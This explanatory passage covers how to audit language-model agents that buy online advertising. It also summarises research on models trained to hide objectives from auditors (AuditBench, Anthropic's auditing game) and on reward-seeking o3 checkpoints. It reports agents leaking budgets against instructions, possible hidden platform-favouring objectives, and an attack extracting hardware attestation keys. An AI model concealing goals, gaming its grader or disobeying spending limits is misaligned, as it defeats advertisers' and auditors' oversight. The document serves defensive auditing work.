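The bidding agents described so far start from a number, such as a target of $10 per conversion, but a language-model agent starts from a written brief, such as "find new customers in Ohio this spring for under $60,000". It has to decide who counts as a new customer, which channels to use and what target to enter. It may also negotiate prices with sellers' software and write the report on its own campaign.

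An ordinary bidding agent usually still places the individual bids. *LBM* (Li, 2026) describes a design from Kuaishou in which a language model reasons about strategy and a second model produces the bids. Bidding needs precise numbers, and language models sometimes hallucinate, presenting invented information as fact. The approach is recent. *RTBAgent* (2025), which gave a language model tools for predicting clicks and choosing among bidding strategies, describes itself as the first system of its kind.

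The language model can choose the wrong settings for the advertiser's brief before the bidder places any bids. Suppose the brief is to increase profit on products with a 20% margin, and the model chooses Target ROAS with a target of 4.0. The bidder hits 4.0 exactly, but the advertiser loses money because it needed a return of 5.0 to break even. An auditor who compared only the settings with the results would find nothing wrong, so the audit has to begin by comparing the brief with the settings.

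### Agents in use in 2026

Google's Ask Advisor works across the company's advertising products. According to Digiday's *‘Trust becomes the product’*, a marketer looking for new customers can ask it to pull product details, set up the campaign, and draw insights from Google Ads and Google Analytics. On Google's closed-loop platform, the company's software can now help choose the goal as well as place the bids and report the results. In June 2026 Google also announced an agent that, according to *Introducing Ask Ad Manager* (Patel, 2026), helps publishers understand their performance and make decisions faster.

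Agencies are testing their own agents. Butler/Till used one to buy an agricultural company a four-week audio campaign from iHeartMedia for just under $10,000. The agency said it paid 42% less per thousand views than the advertiser's benchmark for direct purchases (Brinsa, 2026, *Faster Buying Won’t Fix Programmatic Waste*). The agent doesn't seem to have saved money by accepting worse podcast slots, since 48% of podcast views were in the middle of an episode, against 33% in the conventional plan. But this is one small campaign, reported by the agency that ran it, and a low price doesn't show that the ads sold anything. Georgia-Pacific looked at similar technology and decided it wasn't ready to let agents buy programmatic ads.

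### What goes wrong when a language model buys

Advertising executives often mention agents inventing prices. Digiday (2026) reported that several executives at an industry event in May 2026 cited agents' incorrect CPMs (prices per thousand views) as a reason to supervise them. The executives named no campaign and no amount lost, so their remarks show that buyers worry about the problem but don't show how often it happens.

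Bayer's automated tools favoured the data partners with the longest record of returns, which left money for testing new partners unspent. Their choices fit a reasonable reading of the goal, but Bayer's team also wanted to learn about partners with no record yet. Bayer responded with spending caps and a rule that a person must approve any change an agent recommends.

Another buyer at the event complained that a language model "will reinterpret your intent over time", according to Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying*. An auditor can check for this by comparing the current settings each week with the original brief instead of with last week's settings, because small changes that each look harmless could add up to a different campaign.

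#### Negotiating with a seller's agent

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate with each other over 50 products, including electronics, cars and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller. The researchers gave the buyer the retail price and a budget, set at one of five levels, and told it to get the lowest price and reject anything over budget. They gave the wholesale cost only to the seller.

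Buyers exceeded their budgets at rates from 0.36% to 11.76%, depending on the model. When the budget was above the retail price, some models paid more than retail, often after revealing the budget to a seller that asked for it, though they had been instructed not to reveal it unless necessary. Buyers also bargained less when they had more money, and the average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between budget levels. Weaker models facing a strong seller paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did.

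These models are now old, and the experiment did not involve buying ads. Current models probably break explicit budgets less often, but an advertiser can easily check whether its agent still bargains less when it has more to spend. It could ask the agent to buy the same package of two million podcast views several times, with a budget randomly set at $40,000 or $60,000 each time. If the agent agrees to $20 per thousand views with the smaller budget and $24 with the larger, the advertiser would pay $8,000 more for the same package. The advertiser should stop each negotiation before the order becomes binding, and use several sellers, because a seller may remember the previous offer.

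#### Choosing a bid

Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, tested a much simpler task. They gave each model the value $v$ of winning, a menu of five or seven possible bids, and the estimated chance $\hat p(b)$ of winning with each. The model had to find the bid with the highest expected profit,

$$\hat p(b)\,(v-b).$$

Suppose winning is worth $10. A $6 bid with a 70% chance of winning has an expected profit of $2.80. Bidding $8 raises the chance of winning to 90% but lowers the expected profit by 36%, to $1.80.

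The researchers tested six fairly small open models on 648 decisions each, with chances of winning taken from eBay closing prices, and repeated the test with a simulated ad market. They scored every bid as if the winner paid its own bid. With reasoning fixed at 768 tokens (fragments of words), the models' wrong answers on the eBay data cost 7% to 17% of the profit a calculator would have earned. Five of the models also ran with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which closed 91% to 100% of the gap between their results without reasoning and the calculator's.

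For most of these models, the longer reasoning cost about a cent per decision or less, while the best bid was worth at least $1.75 in every case. An advertiser would gladly pay the extra cent, but the vendor may be the one who decides how long the model reasons. A vendor that charges a flat fee saves money by limiting the reasoning, and its client bears the loss from worse bids. An auditor should ask whether the vendor limits the model's reasoning and how often the model reaches the limit.

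The mistakes also favoured the seller. For four of the models, the highest bid on the menu accounted for 40% to 48% of wrong answers, compared with about 18% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. The researchers shuffled the options, so their order doesn't explain this. The pattern shows again how hard it is to infer an objective from bids. These models had instructions to maximise the bidder's profit and no stake in the seller's, but an auditor who saw the same pattern in a platform's agent might suspect that the platform had told it to raise revenue.

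Khaleti and colleagues also tested a simple program to catch mistakes. It reads the profits in the model's written reasoning and flags any bid that is inconsistent with them. Depending on the model, between 58% and 89% of flagged answers were wrong, and the flags caught 53% to 88% of all wrong answers. Replacing the most suspicious 20% of bids with the calculator's recovered 89% of the calculator's advantage on average, while replacing a random 20% recovered 74%. An auditor can use this method only if the vendor provides the model's written reasoning.

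The study doesn't cover larger models, which may find such a simple menu easy. But the strongest models still have trouble when many business decisions interact. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), 15 frontier models ran a simulated online shop, choosing products, suppliers, prices and advertising budgets. The shop lost money in 51% of runs, and the best strategy written by human experts earned more than twice the best model's average. Advertising is only one of those decisions, so the result doesn't measure how well the models buy ads.

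### Spending caps and human sign-off

A cap on total spending limits an agent's losses but doesn't stop it from wasting the full amount. Popov, in *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, gives the example of an agent with $200,000 that moves $1,000 an hour into a new mix of channels. If the first usable sales figures take 48 hours, the agent has committed $48,000 before anyone can judge the change.

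Popov proposes a separate risk budget, for instance $12,000, that the agent can't exceed until the results meet a standard agreed in advance. In his example, the agent would stop funding the new mix after 12 hours and wait another 36 hours for the figures. The agent must not be able to raise this limit, or reset it by moving the money to another channel or a second agent. The drawback is that tests of incremental sales need so many people that a small risk budget might not cover the test the agent must pass before it can spend more.

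Many agencies also say that a person approves what the agent does. OMD, an Omnicom agency, wants a human to approve agents' changes to campaigns, and an executive at WPP Media said on a panel that humans should be in the loop for every task. Brinsa (2026), in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, asks whether the software enforces human approval. An auditor can find out in a test account by telling the agent to raise a budget and leaving the approval request unanswered. If the budget rises anyway, the software isn't enforcing approval. The auditor should repeat the test through every route the agent can use, because a block in the web interface may not apply to commands that software sends directly.

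Approval can also become a formality. Someone who approves 300 changes in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. The auditor could slip in ten changes with obvious mistakes, such as a wrong country or an extra zero, and count how many the approver rejects. (The test needs a safeguard that cancels any mistakes the approver misses.)

### What the protocols and logs record

AdCP, the Ad Context Protocol, sets out a common way for buyers' and sellers' agents to deal with each other. Its rules for campaign governance use a separate program, the governance agent, to check purchases against a plan:

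1. The buyer registers the plan, with a total budget, a split between channels, the policies that apply and whether a person must review each action.
2. The buyer's agent submits its intended action for checking before it looks for ad space.
3. The seller asks for its own check before it carries out the order.
4. Someone reports the outcome and the amount committed.
5. The buyer can retrieve the record of checks, outcomes and budget use.

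The seller's separate check is the most valuable part because it works even if the buyer's agent hasn't asked permission. The protocol also hides the total budget from the seller by default, which is a sensible precaution given how often the buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment overpaid after revealing their budgets.

AdCP's budget control may allow overspending. According to its technical documentation, an approval doesn't commit any money, and the remaining budget falls only when someone reports the outcome. Suppose a plan authorises $500,000 and an agent requests approval for two $300,000 orders before reporting the outcome of either. Each order fits the plan, but together they exceed it by $100,000. A well-built governance agent would count pending orders, and an auditor can test for this by submitting two such orders at once.

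AdCP also produces a digital fingerprint of the plan, so anyone with a copy can confirm which version a check used. But the plan may be wrong. If the language model wrote in a budget of $500,000 when the brief said $50,000, every later check would approve the overspending. The auditor therefore needs the original brief as well as the log. Campaign governance is still experimental in AdCP 3.0, and sellers have to declare that they support it.

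AdCP orders can also wait for approval from a person on the seller's side. Prebid's *create media buy* gives an example of a $50,000 video order that comes back with the status "pending_approval".

The IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, announced a rival set of protocols in January 2026 and named it AAMP in February, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab names its agentic ad initiative AAMP*. Monks (2026), a digital agency, describes a hierarchy in which a portfolio manager agent sets strategy and specialist agents carry it out in each channel. The brief can also change meaning as it passes between these agents, so the auditor needs the instructions they exchanged.

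A later AAMP release makes any path that commits spending "deterministic and provable", and requires human approval outside set value thresholds, as The Desk (2026) reports. In other words, the same inputs should always lead to the same spending decision, which isn't generally true of a language model. TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Upgrades Open Framework for Agentic Advertising* also lists fixed limits on negotiation and server-side checks on every path that can change a price. Those checks should stop an invented price from reaching an order, provided they compare it with the seller's real one. (Both outlets number the release 2.3, while MarTech's *IAB Tech Lab gets AI agents ready for real advertising* calls what seems to be the same release 2.1, so an auditor should note exactly which version a vendor runs.)

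A provable spending path presumably leaves a record of each commitment. To judge a negotiation, the auditor also needs the offers, counteroffers and rejected options, and an advertiser should ask its vendor whether the software keeps them. The Tech Lab's registry of agents is less useful here. According to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab's agent registry hits 10 with Amazon*, the registry checks that a company's domain name, legal entity and privacy identifiers match. This check establishes who runs an agent but not how well it buys.

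Some agencies already use logs outside these protocols. Rise, which has been testing buying agents with a supermarket client since June, uses a log from the SSP PubMatic. It records the time and details of every change and how the agent made it, according to Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging*. Rise's staff can also ask the agent why it made a change. The log is good evidence of what happened, but the model's explanation is much weaker evidence because it is written afterwards and may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

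A model's decision can differ even from the reasoning it wrote beforehand. In Khaleti and colleagues' eBay test, one model's recorded answer matched the choice stated in its reasoning only 57% of the time, mostly because the researchers' software asked for an answer before the model had formally ended its reasoning. When they fixed this, the rate rose to 95%. An auditor who finds such a mismatch should check the surrounding software before attributing it to the model.

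### Replaying a brief and checking the report

Another check is to give the agent a task with a known answer. Advertising data change constantly, so last month's correct answer may be wrong today. In *AD-Bench*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) solved this at Tencent by recording the steps that human experts took to answer real customers' questions. Before each test, the researchers rerun those steps on current data to get the right answer.

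The benchmark's 225 questions range from looking up yesterday's total cost to combining several conditions into a judgement. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.7, answered 76.9% of them correctly on the first attempt and 61.4% of the hardest group. Newer models probably do better. Many of the mistakes would be hard to spot in a report, because the agent used a reasonable method with the wrong dates, campaign filter or attribution window.

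A single correct answer is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. On the hardest questions, DeepSeek-V4 was right on the first attempt 55.4% of the time and at least once in three attempts 73.5% of the time. An agent that handles a brief correctly 80% of the time will probably pass one replay, but it has only a 33% chance of passing five in a row.

Most buying briefs don't have one correct plan, but an auditor can still check whether the agent's plan follows the brief's dates, countries, excluded sites and total budget. The auditor can also put a deliberate contradiction in the brief. If a brief sets a limit of $60,000 for 30 days but asks the agent to spend $3,000 a day, which adds up to $90,000, the agent should ask which figure to follow. An agent that spends $90,000 without asking has failed, and even one that stays within $60,000 has guessed which instruction the advertiser meant.

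After a real campaign, the auditor can recalculate the figures in the agent's report from the account's records. If the report lists 6,000 conversions at $9.40 each, the account should show about $56,400 of spending over the same dates. For a negotiated purchase, the auditor compares the seller's final offer with the order, the invoice and the report. If the seller offered $18 per thousand views and the order lists $20, the error happened before the invoice, and comparing the invoice with the order would miss it.

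On a closed-loop platform, this comparison tests only whether the language model summarised the account correctly, because errors in the platform's own records would also appear in the summary.

### What access to the model adds

A platform could also train its agent to favour the platform's own ad space and to offer plausible reasons for those choices. Omnicom has asked the major platforms for written commitments that their agents ignore the platforms' revenue targets, according to Digiday's *Omnicom Media Group looks for more clarity on the role of AI*. An auditor testing such a commitment would have to look for an objective that the agent doesn't disclose.

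In a 2025 exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a language model. They trained the model to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in its training would reward, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without being told the objective. The three teams with access to its internal weights and training data all found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. With only four teams and one model, the exercise can't show how much the weights and the training data each helped, or rule out that the fourth team was unlucky.

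*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion or a secret political loyalty, and had been trained further not to confess it. An AI investigator could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses at its planted behaviour.

| Investigator's access | Runs that found the behaviour |
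|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internal state to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or altered the audited model's internals raised the success rate for some kinds of training but not others. The investigator, a fairly small model (Claude Haiku 4.5), sometimes ignored useful evidence or couldn't tell it from noise, and a stronger model might have used the tools better. The most effective tool didn't need access to the internals, but it had to send the audited model text outside the usual chat format, which the chat box in an ad account wouldn't normally allow.

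The investigator reliably found self-promotion through ordinary chat, which is mildly encouraging because favouring the owner's ad space is a similar behaviour. But self-promotion appeared in the models' everyday answers, and an agent that favours its owner only when dividing large budgets would be harder to catch by chatting with it.

An agent can also acquire an unwanted goal without anyone planting one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training, none of which had received safety training. The researchers used invented documents to teach the models that the grader rewarded one thing and the users or developers wanted another. The models often did what the grader rewarded, and later versions did so more. If a company graded a buying agent partly on how much of the budget it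 spent, the agent might learn to favour spending even when the advertiser asked for savings. An auditor with access to the training records could look for such a grade directly.

These studies show that language models can have goals they don't disclose, and that auditors often fail to find those goals through chat alone. None of the studies tested an agent that buys ads, so they don't establish that any ad platform's agent has such a goal.

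An advertiser can test whether an agent favours the platform's own ad space without access to the model. The advertiser gives the agent the same brief and the same two offers many times, randomly swapping which offer is labelled as the platform's and which as a rival's. If the agent puts 60% of the budget into an offer when it carries the platform's name and 40% when it doesn't, the name is affecting the decision. That isn't necessarily favouritism, because the agent may have good evidence that the platform's ads sell more. The advertiser can account for this by including expected sales in both offers, or by repeating the test with two rivals that have similar records and checking whether their names matter as much.

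## Disclosure standards and cryptographic proof of how an agent ran

An advertiser would need fewer tests if platforms had to explain how their auctions and agents work. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (January 2026) is the first industry standard for such disclosure. It lists what an auction's operator must tell advertisers and what an auditor must check before the MRC accredits the auction. In AdExchanger's *The MRC Wants Ad Tech To Get Honest*, Ben Hovaness, the Omnicom executive who led the project, compares ad auctions with Sotheby's, which gives bidders its rules and fees when they arrive.

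The standard leaves auction design to companies. A platform can charge the first price, the second price or a price set by its own rule, as long as it explains which it uses.

### What accreditation requires

The table gives the main rules for closed-loop platforms. The rules on reports and changes apply to every ad auction.

| Subject | Required | Only encouraged, or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Auction type | State the type and how a winning bid becomes a final price | Exact algorithms can stay secret |
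| Factors that alter a bid | Name them, report relevance scores, and have conversion predictions independently validated | Deducting fees before the auction and discounts after it |
| Reserve prices | Disclose them, report them before and after the auction, and apply the same floor to all buyers | Campaign summaries may be enough where prices change dynamically |
| Pacing (spreading a budget over time) | Explain the method and offer both even and custom pacing | Forecasts and advice on bidding |
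| Changes | Announce material changes in advance, keep a version history and assess the impact | The length of the notice period |
| Reports | Show how prices arose, line by line where feasible, normally within 48 hours | Sharing bid data with outside measurement firms |

The rule on bid factors covers the difference between the bid an advertiser enters and the bid the auction uses. If an advertiser enters $2 and the platform multiplies it by 0.8 for relevance and 1.5 for the chance of a sale, the auction treats the bid as $2.40. An advertiser that knew both factors could tell a weak ad from a low bid. The rule should also expose a bid subsidy like the one a former Meta employee alleges, because a 100% subsidy would turn the same $2 bid into $4.

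The pacing explanation has to specify whether the system lowers its bids or skips auctions to stay within a budget. Outsiders had to use click prices to tell these two behaviours apart after Google's change of August 2026.

Amazon would find the rule on reserve prices hardest to follow. The Next Web's *Nobody can predict Amazon’s ad reserve prices, including Amazon* (2026) reports Amazon's argument that its reserve prices arise in real time and nobody can know them in advance. Amazon could perhaps send the reserve price to an advertiser's software just before each auction, but an advertiser with a standing bid couldn't react to it.

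The standard's definition of a reserve also leaves a loophole for soft reserves. The MRC defines a reserve as the price below which the auctioneer won't sell, but Amazon does sell below its soft reserve. An auditor might therefore have to rely instead on the rule requiring platforms to explain how a winning bid becomes a final price.

Most auctions on the open web use a message format called OpenRTB. The standard requires companies to fill in some fields that OpenRTB leaves optional, including a transaction ID, the kind of shared identifier that would have helped PwC match its British records. Sellers have to provide this ID only if the DSP adopts "multi-bid", which means sending several bids for the same ad view. AdExchanger describes this as a compromise, since publishers learn more about the competition for their space and buyers learn more about what they are bidding on.

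The standard's required fields don't include the auction type. An agency executive says in Digiday's *‘Frogs in the boiling water’* that log-level data from independent DSPs lack it about 70% of the time. The standard's general rule that buyers must be able to see how a price was determined should cover the auction type, but an auditor could check a required field far more easily.

### The model card

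The MRC concludes that platforms should explain their auctions, though a platform might argue that machine learning makes its auction too complicated to explain and that advertisers should judge it by results. An advertiser that keeps losing auctions needs to know whether its ads are poor or the platform has a software bug or a hidden fee, and it can't tell from results alone.

Platforms with such systems must therefore disclose the rules and variables that set prices and pick winners. They must also list the factors that contributed most to an ad's placement and price, and provide a model card, a short document describing a model's training data, intended uses, known limits and performance. For an auction, the card must also record the current objective function, the weight on each goal, and how often the weights change.

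Of all the rules in the standard, this one comes closest to requiring disclosure of the working objective. Consider the earlier example of an agent that maximises $\sum_j (v_j + \mu p_j)x_j$, where $v_j$ is the predicted sales value and $p_j$ is what the advertiser pays. An accurate card for that agent would show that payments to the platform carry a weight of $\mu$. If the platform raised $\mu$ from zero to 0.1 in November, the version history would show the date of the change.

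A card can be accurate and still leave out the platform's influence. A revenue condition like Kuaishou's applies when the platform chooses between algorithms, so it needn't appear on the card for the algorithm the platform keeps. It is also unclear how precise the weights must be. The standard calls for "high-level disclosure" of complex systems and elsewhere exempts algorithm details, so a platform could argue that ranking its goals is enough. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could look at the exact weights and confirm that the public summary is fair.

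The standard's biggest omission concerns the bidding agent itself. It focuses on auctions and covers the agent mainly through pacing and bid adjustments. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists "seller operated buying agents" and collusion between algorithms among the topics for new AI standards, which the council expects to finish in phases by early 2027. Until then, the guidance suggests questions for advertisers to ask, such as how often a company retrains its models and what it uses as ground truth when it does.

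### Who has agreed to an audit

Accreditation is voluntary and requires an audit every year. According to *Explaining Media Rating Council* (Rijo, 2026), an independent accounting firm does the audit at the audited company's expense, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The Media Rating Council (2026) lists no accreditation of an auction among its decisions for April to June 2026. That was the first full quarter after publication, and a first audit can take years. One outdoor-advertising measurement firm completed its preliminary audit in August 2021, and the council reviewed the firm's first full audit in March 2024. The lack of accredited auctions therefore doesn't show that platforms have refused audits.

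Meta, TikTok, X, Microsoft, LinkedIn and The Trade Desk belonged to the group that worked on the standard, but membership doesn't commit them to an audit. Google and Amazon didn't take part. Hovaness thinks the standard will spread if enough large advertisers ask platforms for it. That may be optimistic, since another agency executive told Digiday that clients don't much mind manipulated auctions as long as performance is good.

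Advertisers also need to check what an accreditation covers. In June 2026 the MRC renewed its accreditation of Amazon's Sponsored Products, two months before the FTC sued over the prices of those ads. The accreditation covers click counts, so an auditor could verify every click without examining what Amazon charged for it.

Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, objected to the draft standard because MRC members can help write the rules, vote on them and then seek accreditation under them. PPC Land's *Check My Ads challenges auction transparency standards* reports that under the MRC's code of conduct, as supplied to Congress in 2009, the measurement services it accredited could not be members. An outside accounting firm reduces this conflict of interest during the audit, but it can't strengthen a weak rule.

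One rule, which platforms will probably welcome, lets them report on a representative sample of auctions, or in campaign-level aggregates, to save computing costs. A sample would immediately reveal a fault that affects 80% of clicks, but it can miss rarer ones. If a platform charges an advertiser the wrong price in 100 auctions and gives details for a random 1% of all auctions, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 appears in the sample.

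### What the law requires

In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act gives advertisers a right to some of this information from companies designated as gatekeepers. The European Commission has designated the ad services of Google, Meta and Amazon. On request, a gatekeeper must tell an advertiser each day, free of charge, what the advertiser paid for each ad, including any "deductions and surcharges", and which metrics determined the price. It must also say what the publisher received, or give an average if the publisher doesn't consent to sharing that figure. The Act also entitles advertisers to the data they need to verify the ad space independently.

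These rights help an auditor trace fees and compare prices with bids. They cover only the ads the advertiser bought, so the auditor can't use them to measure regret, which depends on the auctions the agent lost.

The EU's Media Freedom Act requires companies that measure audiences with proprietary systems to explain their methods to media companies and advertisers, and to have those methods independently audited once a year. In *EU Audience Measurement Regulation*, van Drunen, Dodds and colleagues (2026) write that policymakers mainly want media organisations to understand how platforms allocate and price advertising revenue. An advertiser may learn from the required disclosures how a platform counts viewers, but little about how its agent bids for them.

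No general federal law in the United States entitles advertisers to auction data. The FTC can sue over deceptive statements, which encourages companies to describe their auctions accurately but may also encourage them to say as little as possible. The *Rulemaking Petition to Issue a Regulation of Advertising Technology Companies and Agencies* (January 2023) asked the FTC for something closer to the European approach, with rules on auction data and on the conduct of buyers' and sellers' software. The MRC's voluntary standard could still gain some legal force, because the FTC could act against a platform that falsely claimed in public to follow it.

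### Publishing a commitment

Disclosure tells an advertiser which rules should have run. Cryptography can provide evidence of which ones did, and the simplest tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

1. The platform takes a file, such as its pricing code or a model card, and adds a long random number.
2. It runs both through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint where everyone sees the same one.
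3. Later it gives the file and the random number to an auditor, who recomputes the fingerprint and compares.

Changing one character in the file changes the fingerprint, and finding a second file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Without the random number, a rival could guess a bid by computing the fingerprint of every possible value and seeing which one matched, since a bid in whole cents up to $10 has only 1,000 possible values.

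A computer can fingerprint a bid in about a microsecond, which is negligible in a typical ad auction that the MRC says takes less than a tenth of a second. A platform could fingerprint every entry in its version history today, which would prevent it from rewriting the history after a complaint, but it could still fingerprint one version and run another.

### Sealed bids with deposits

Commitments can also stop a seller from inventing a rival bid after it has seen the real ones. In 2020 Ferreira and Weinberg designed a second-price auction of this kind, called a deferred revelation auction:

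1. Each bidder sends the seller a commitment to its bid and puts down a deposit.
2. The seller forwards all the commitments to all the bidders, which fixes the list of bids.
3. The bidders open their commitments.
4. The highest opened bid wins and pays the second-highest, or the reserve price if that is higher. Anyone who leaves a commitment sealed loses the deposit.

The seller can still submit a fake bid at the first step, but it has to choose the amount without seeing the other bids. Suppose the reserve is $5 and there is one real bidder, whose value is equally likely to be anything from zero to $10. The seller enters a fake bid of $7.

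In 30% of auctions the real bid is above $7, and the seller earns an extra $2. In 20% it falls between $5 and $7, so the fake bid would win. The seller prefers to leave the fake sealed and take $5 from the real bidder. If that costs nothing, the fake bid earns the seller an extra 60 cents per auction on average. With a $5 deposit, the unopened fakes cost it $1 per auction on average, and the trick loses 40 cents. (The deposit has to go to somebody other than the seller.)

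The guarantee holds when bidders rarely have very high values, but Ferreira and Weinberg show that it can fail when such values are more common.

Ad auctions pose two further problems. The first is time, because bidders have to answer twice. If one exchange of messages between companies takes 40 milliseconds, two take 80, which leaves 20 milliseconds for everything else.

The second problem is worse on a closed-loop platform, where the seller's own agent chooses the bid, so the seller knows the bid before it is revealed. If the agent is about to commit to $8, the seller can enter a fake bid of $7.99 and open it without risking the deposit. The protection works only if software outside the seller's control chooses the bid and keeps it secret until every commitment is in.

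### Lists of real bidders, and operators without a stake

In *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026) extend this theory to markets for shared capacity, such as cloud computing and mobile networks. They prove that Akbarpour and Li's trilemma also holds in these markets, and commitments are again a way to avoid it.

Two of their conditions would be useful in an ad audit. The first is a check of every bidder against a list of genuine participants. In computed examples, fake bids raised the operator's revenue by 0.9% to 2.2% of the total value the market was expected to create, while the price manipulation used in the proof raised it by at most about 0.02%. The verification procedure caught every alteration of the records that the team tried, but it missed the fake bidder when they removed the participant list. The list wouldn't stop a real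 company from bidding as a favour to the seller.

The second condition can be met without cryptography. An operator has no reason to rig prices if the payments bypass it and it has no stake in, or affiliation with, the companies that receive them. Lovén and colleagues find that any ownership stake breaks the guarantee. An independent exchange that charged a flat fee per auction might qualify, but one that takes a percentage of each sale would not. A closed-loop platform can't meet the condition because it owns the ad space.

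### Hardware that reports which code ran

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment. An auditor could use it to check an auction or a bidding agent as follows:

1. The auditor reviews the code and records its fingerprint.
2. The platform loads the code into the protected area, and the processor computes the fingerprint of what it loaded.
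3. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.
5. The program signs each bid or price it produces, so that the advertiser can match it to the reviewed code.

This is fast enough for live auctions. The protection often slows a program by less than 10%, which adds less than 2 milliseconds to a 20-millisecond computation. Google built bidding and auction software for such hardware as part of Privacy Sandbox, its discontinued project for targeting ads without third-party cookies.

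The last step, signing the results, matters as much as the report, because without it a platform could run the reviewed program for the auditor and a different one for its customers. A platform could also run the reviewed program on the same ad view with three different reserve prices and bill the highest result. To prevent both, the program should number its auctions and refuse to run the same one twice, and the advertiser should dispute any charge without a valid signature.

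Frequent updates also make auditing difficult. If an agent retrains its model every hour, its fingerprint changes every hour, and nobody can review 24 models a day. The auditor can instead review the training program and have the hardware confirm that this program produced each new model.

The main security risk on a closed-loop platform is that the party under audit usually keeps the machines in its own building. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract the keys that sign these reports, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. A large platform would take a serious legal risk by doing this to its own machines. An auditor who doesn't want to rely on that deterrent could ask for the program to run in a data centre that a third company controls.

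### Zero-knowledge proofs of a bid

A zero-knowledge proof can let an auditor verify that a computation was correct without trusting the hardware or seeing the model's weights. The platform first publishes a commitment to its model. When the agent bids, the platform also commits to the input data about that ad view. It then generates a proof that the committed model, given the committed input, produces that bid. The auditor checks the proof against the two commitments.

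With the standard bid formula $b_j = m\,T v_j$, the proof would cover the prediction $v_j$ and the multiplication by the target $T$ and the multiplier $m$. It could also cover the feedback rule that set $m$. If the formula gives 7.2 cents, a platform that had bid 9 cents couldn't produce a valid proof.

Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes, 9,000 times as long as an ad auction, to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. Most bidding models are far smaller, so their proofs take much less time. Proof systems also generally work in whole numbers, so the platform has to round its model's weights. It has to use the rounded model for its real bids too, or the proof will be for a slightly different model from the one that bids.

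The platform doesn't need to finish the proof before the auction ends, though. It can combine the fingerprints of an hour's bids into a single fingerprint and publish it, so that any later change to the log would be detectable. The auditor then picks bids at random, and the platform has to prove that the committed model produced them. If one bid in 1,000 didn't come from that model, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such bid. At ten seconds per proof, a single machine could prove the whole sample in a little over eight hours.

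The auditor has to choose the sample after the platform publishes the fingerprint. Otherwise, the platform could behave well only on the bids it expects to prove. The auditor should also compare the log with the advertiser's invoices, because a bid missing from the log cannot be sampled.

### False data and bad objectives

Both the hardware and the proofs show that a program correctly calculated a bid from its inputs, but those inputs can still be wrong. For example, an agent that has learned from fake form submissions will overbid for bot traffic, even if the platform can prove that it calculated every bid correctly.

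An advertiser can protect the data it supplies by signing each sale its staff have confirmed and requiring the proof to show that the agent learned only from signed sales. The platform still provides most of the other inputs, such as the visitor's device and search history. A signature from the platform would show where those inputs came from, but not whether they were accurate.

A proof can also be correct when the agent's objective is bad. If the committed formula gives the platform's revenue a weight of 0.1, the proof confirms that the agent applied that weight. The auditor therefore has to know what the formula contains, either from the model card or from the platform. If the formula is simple, the platform could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the weight on its own revenue is zero without revealing anything else.

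That is much harder for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, because its goal doesn't appear as a number in the finished model. The platform's proof would have to cover the entire training run, which may involve billions of steps, whereas a proof for one bid covers a single run of the model. For now, an auditor would do better to read the reward code under a confidentiality agreement, rerun part of the training, and use the published fingerprints to check that the resulting model is the one placing bids.
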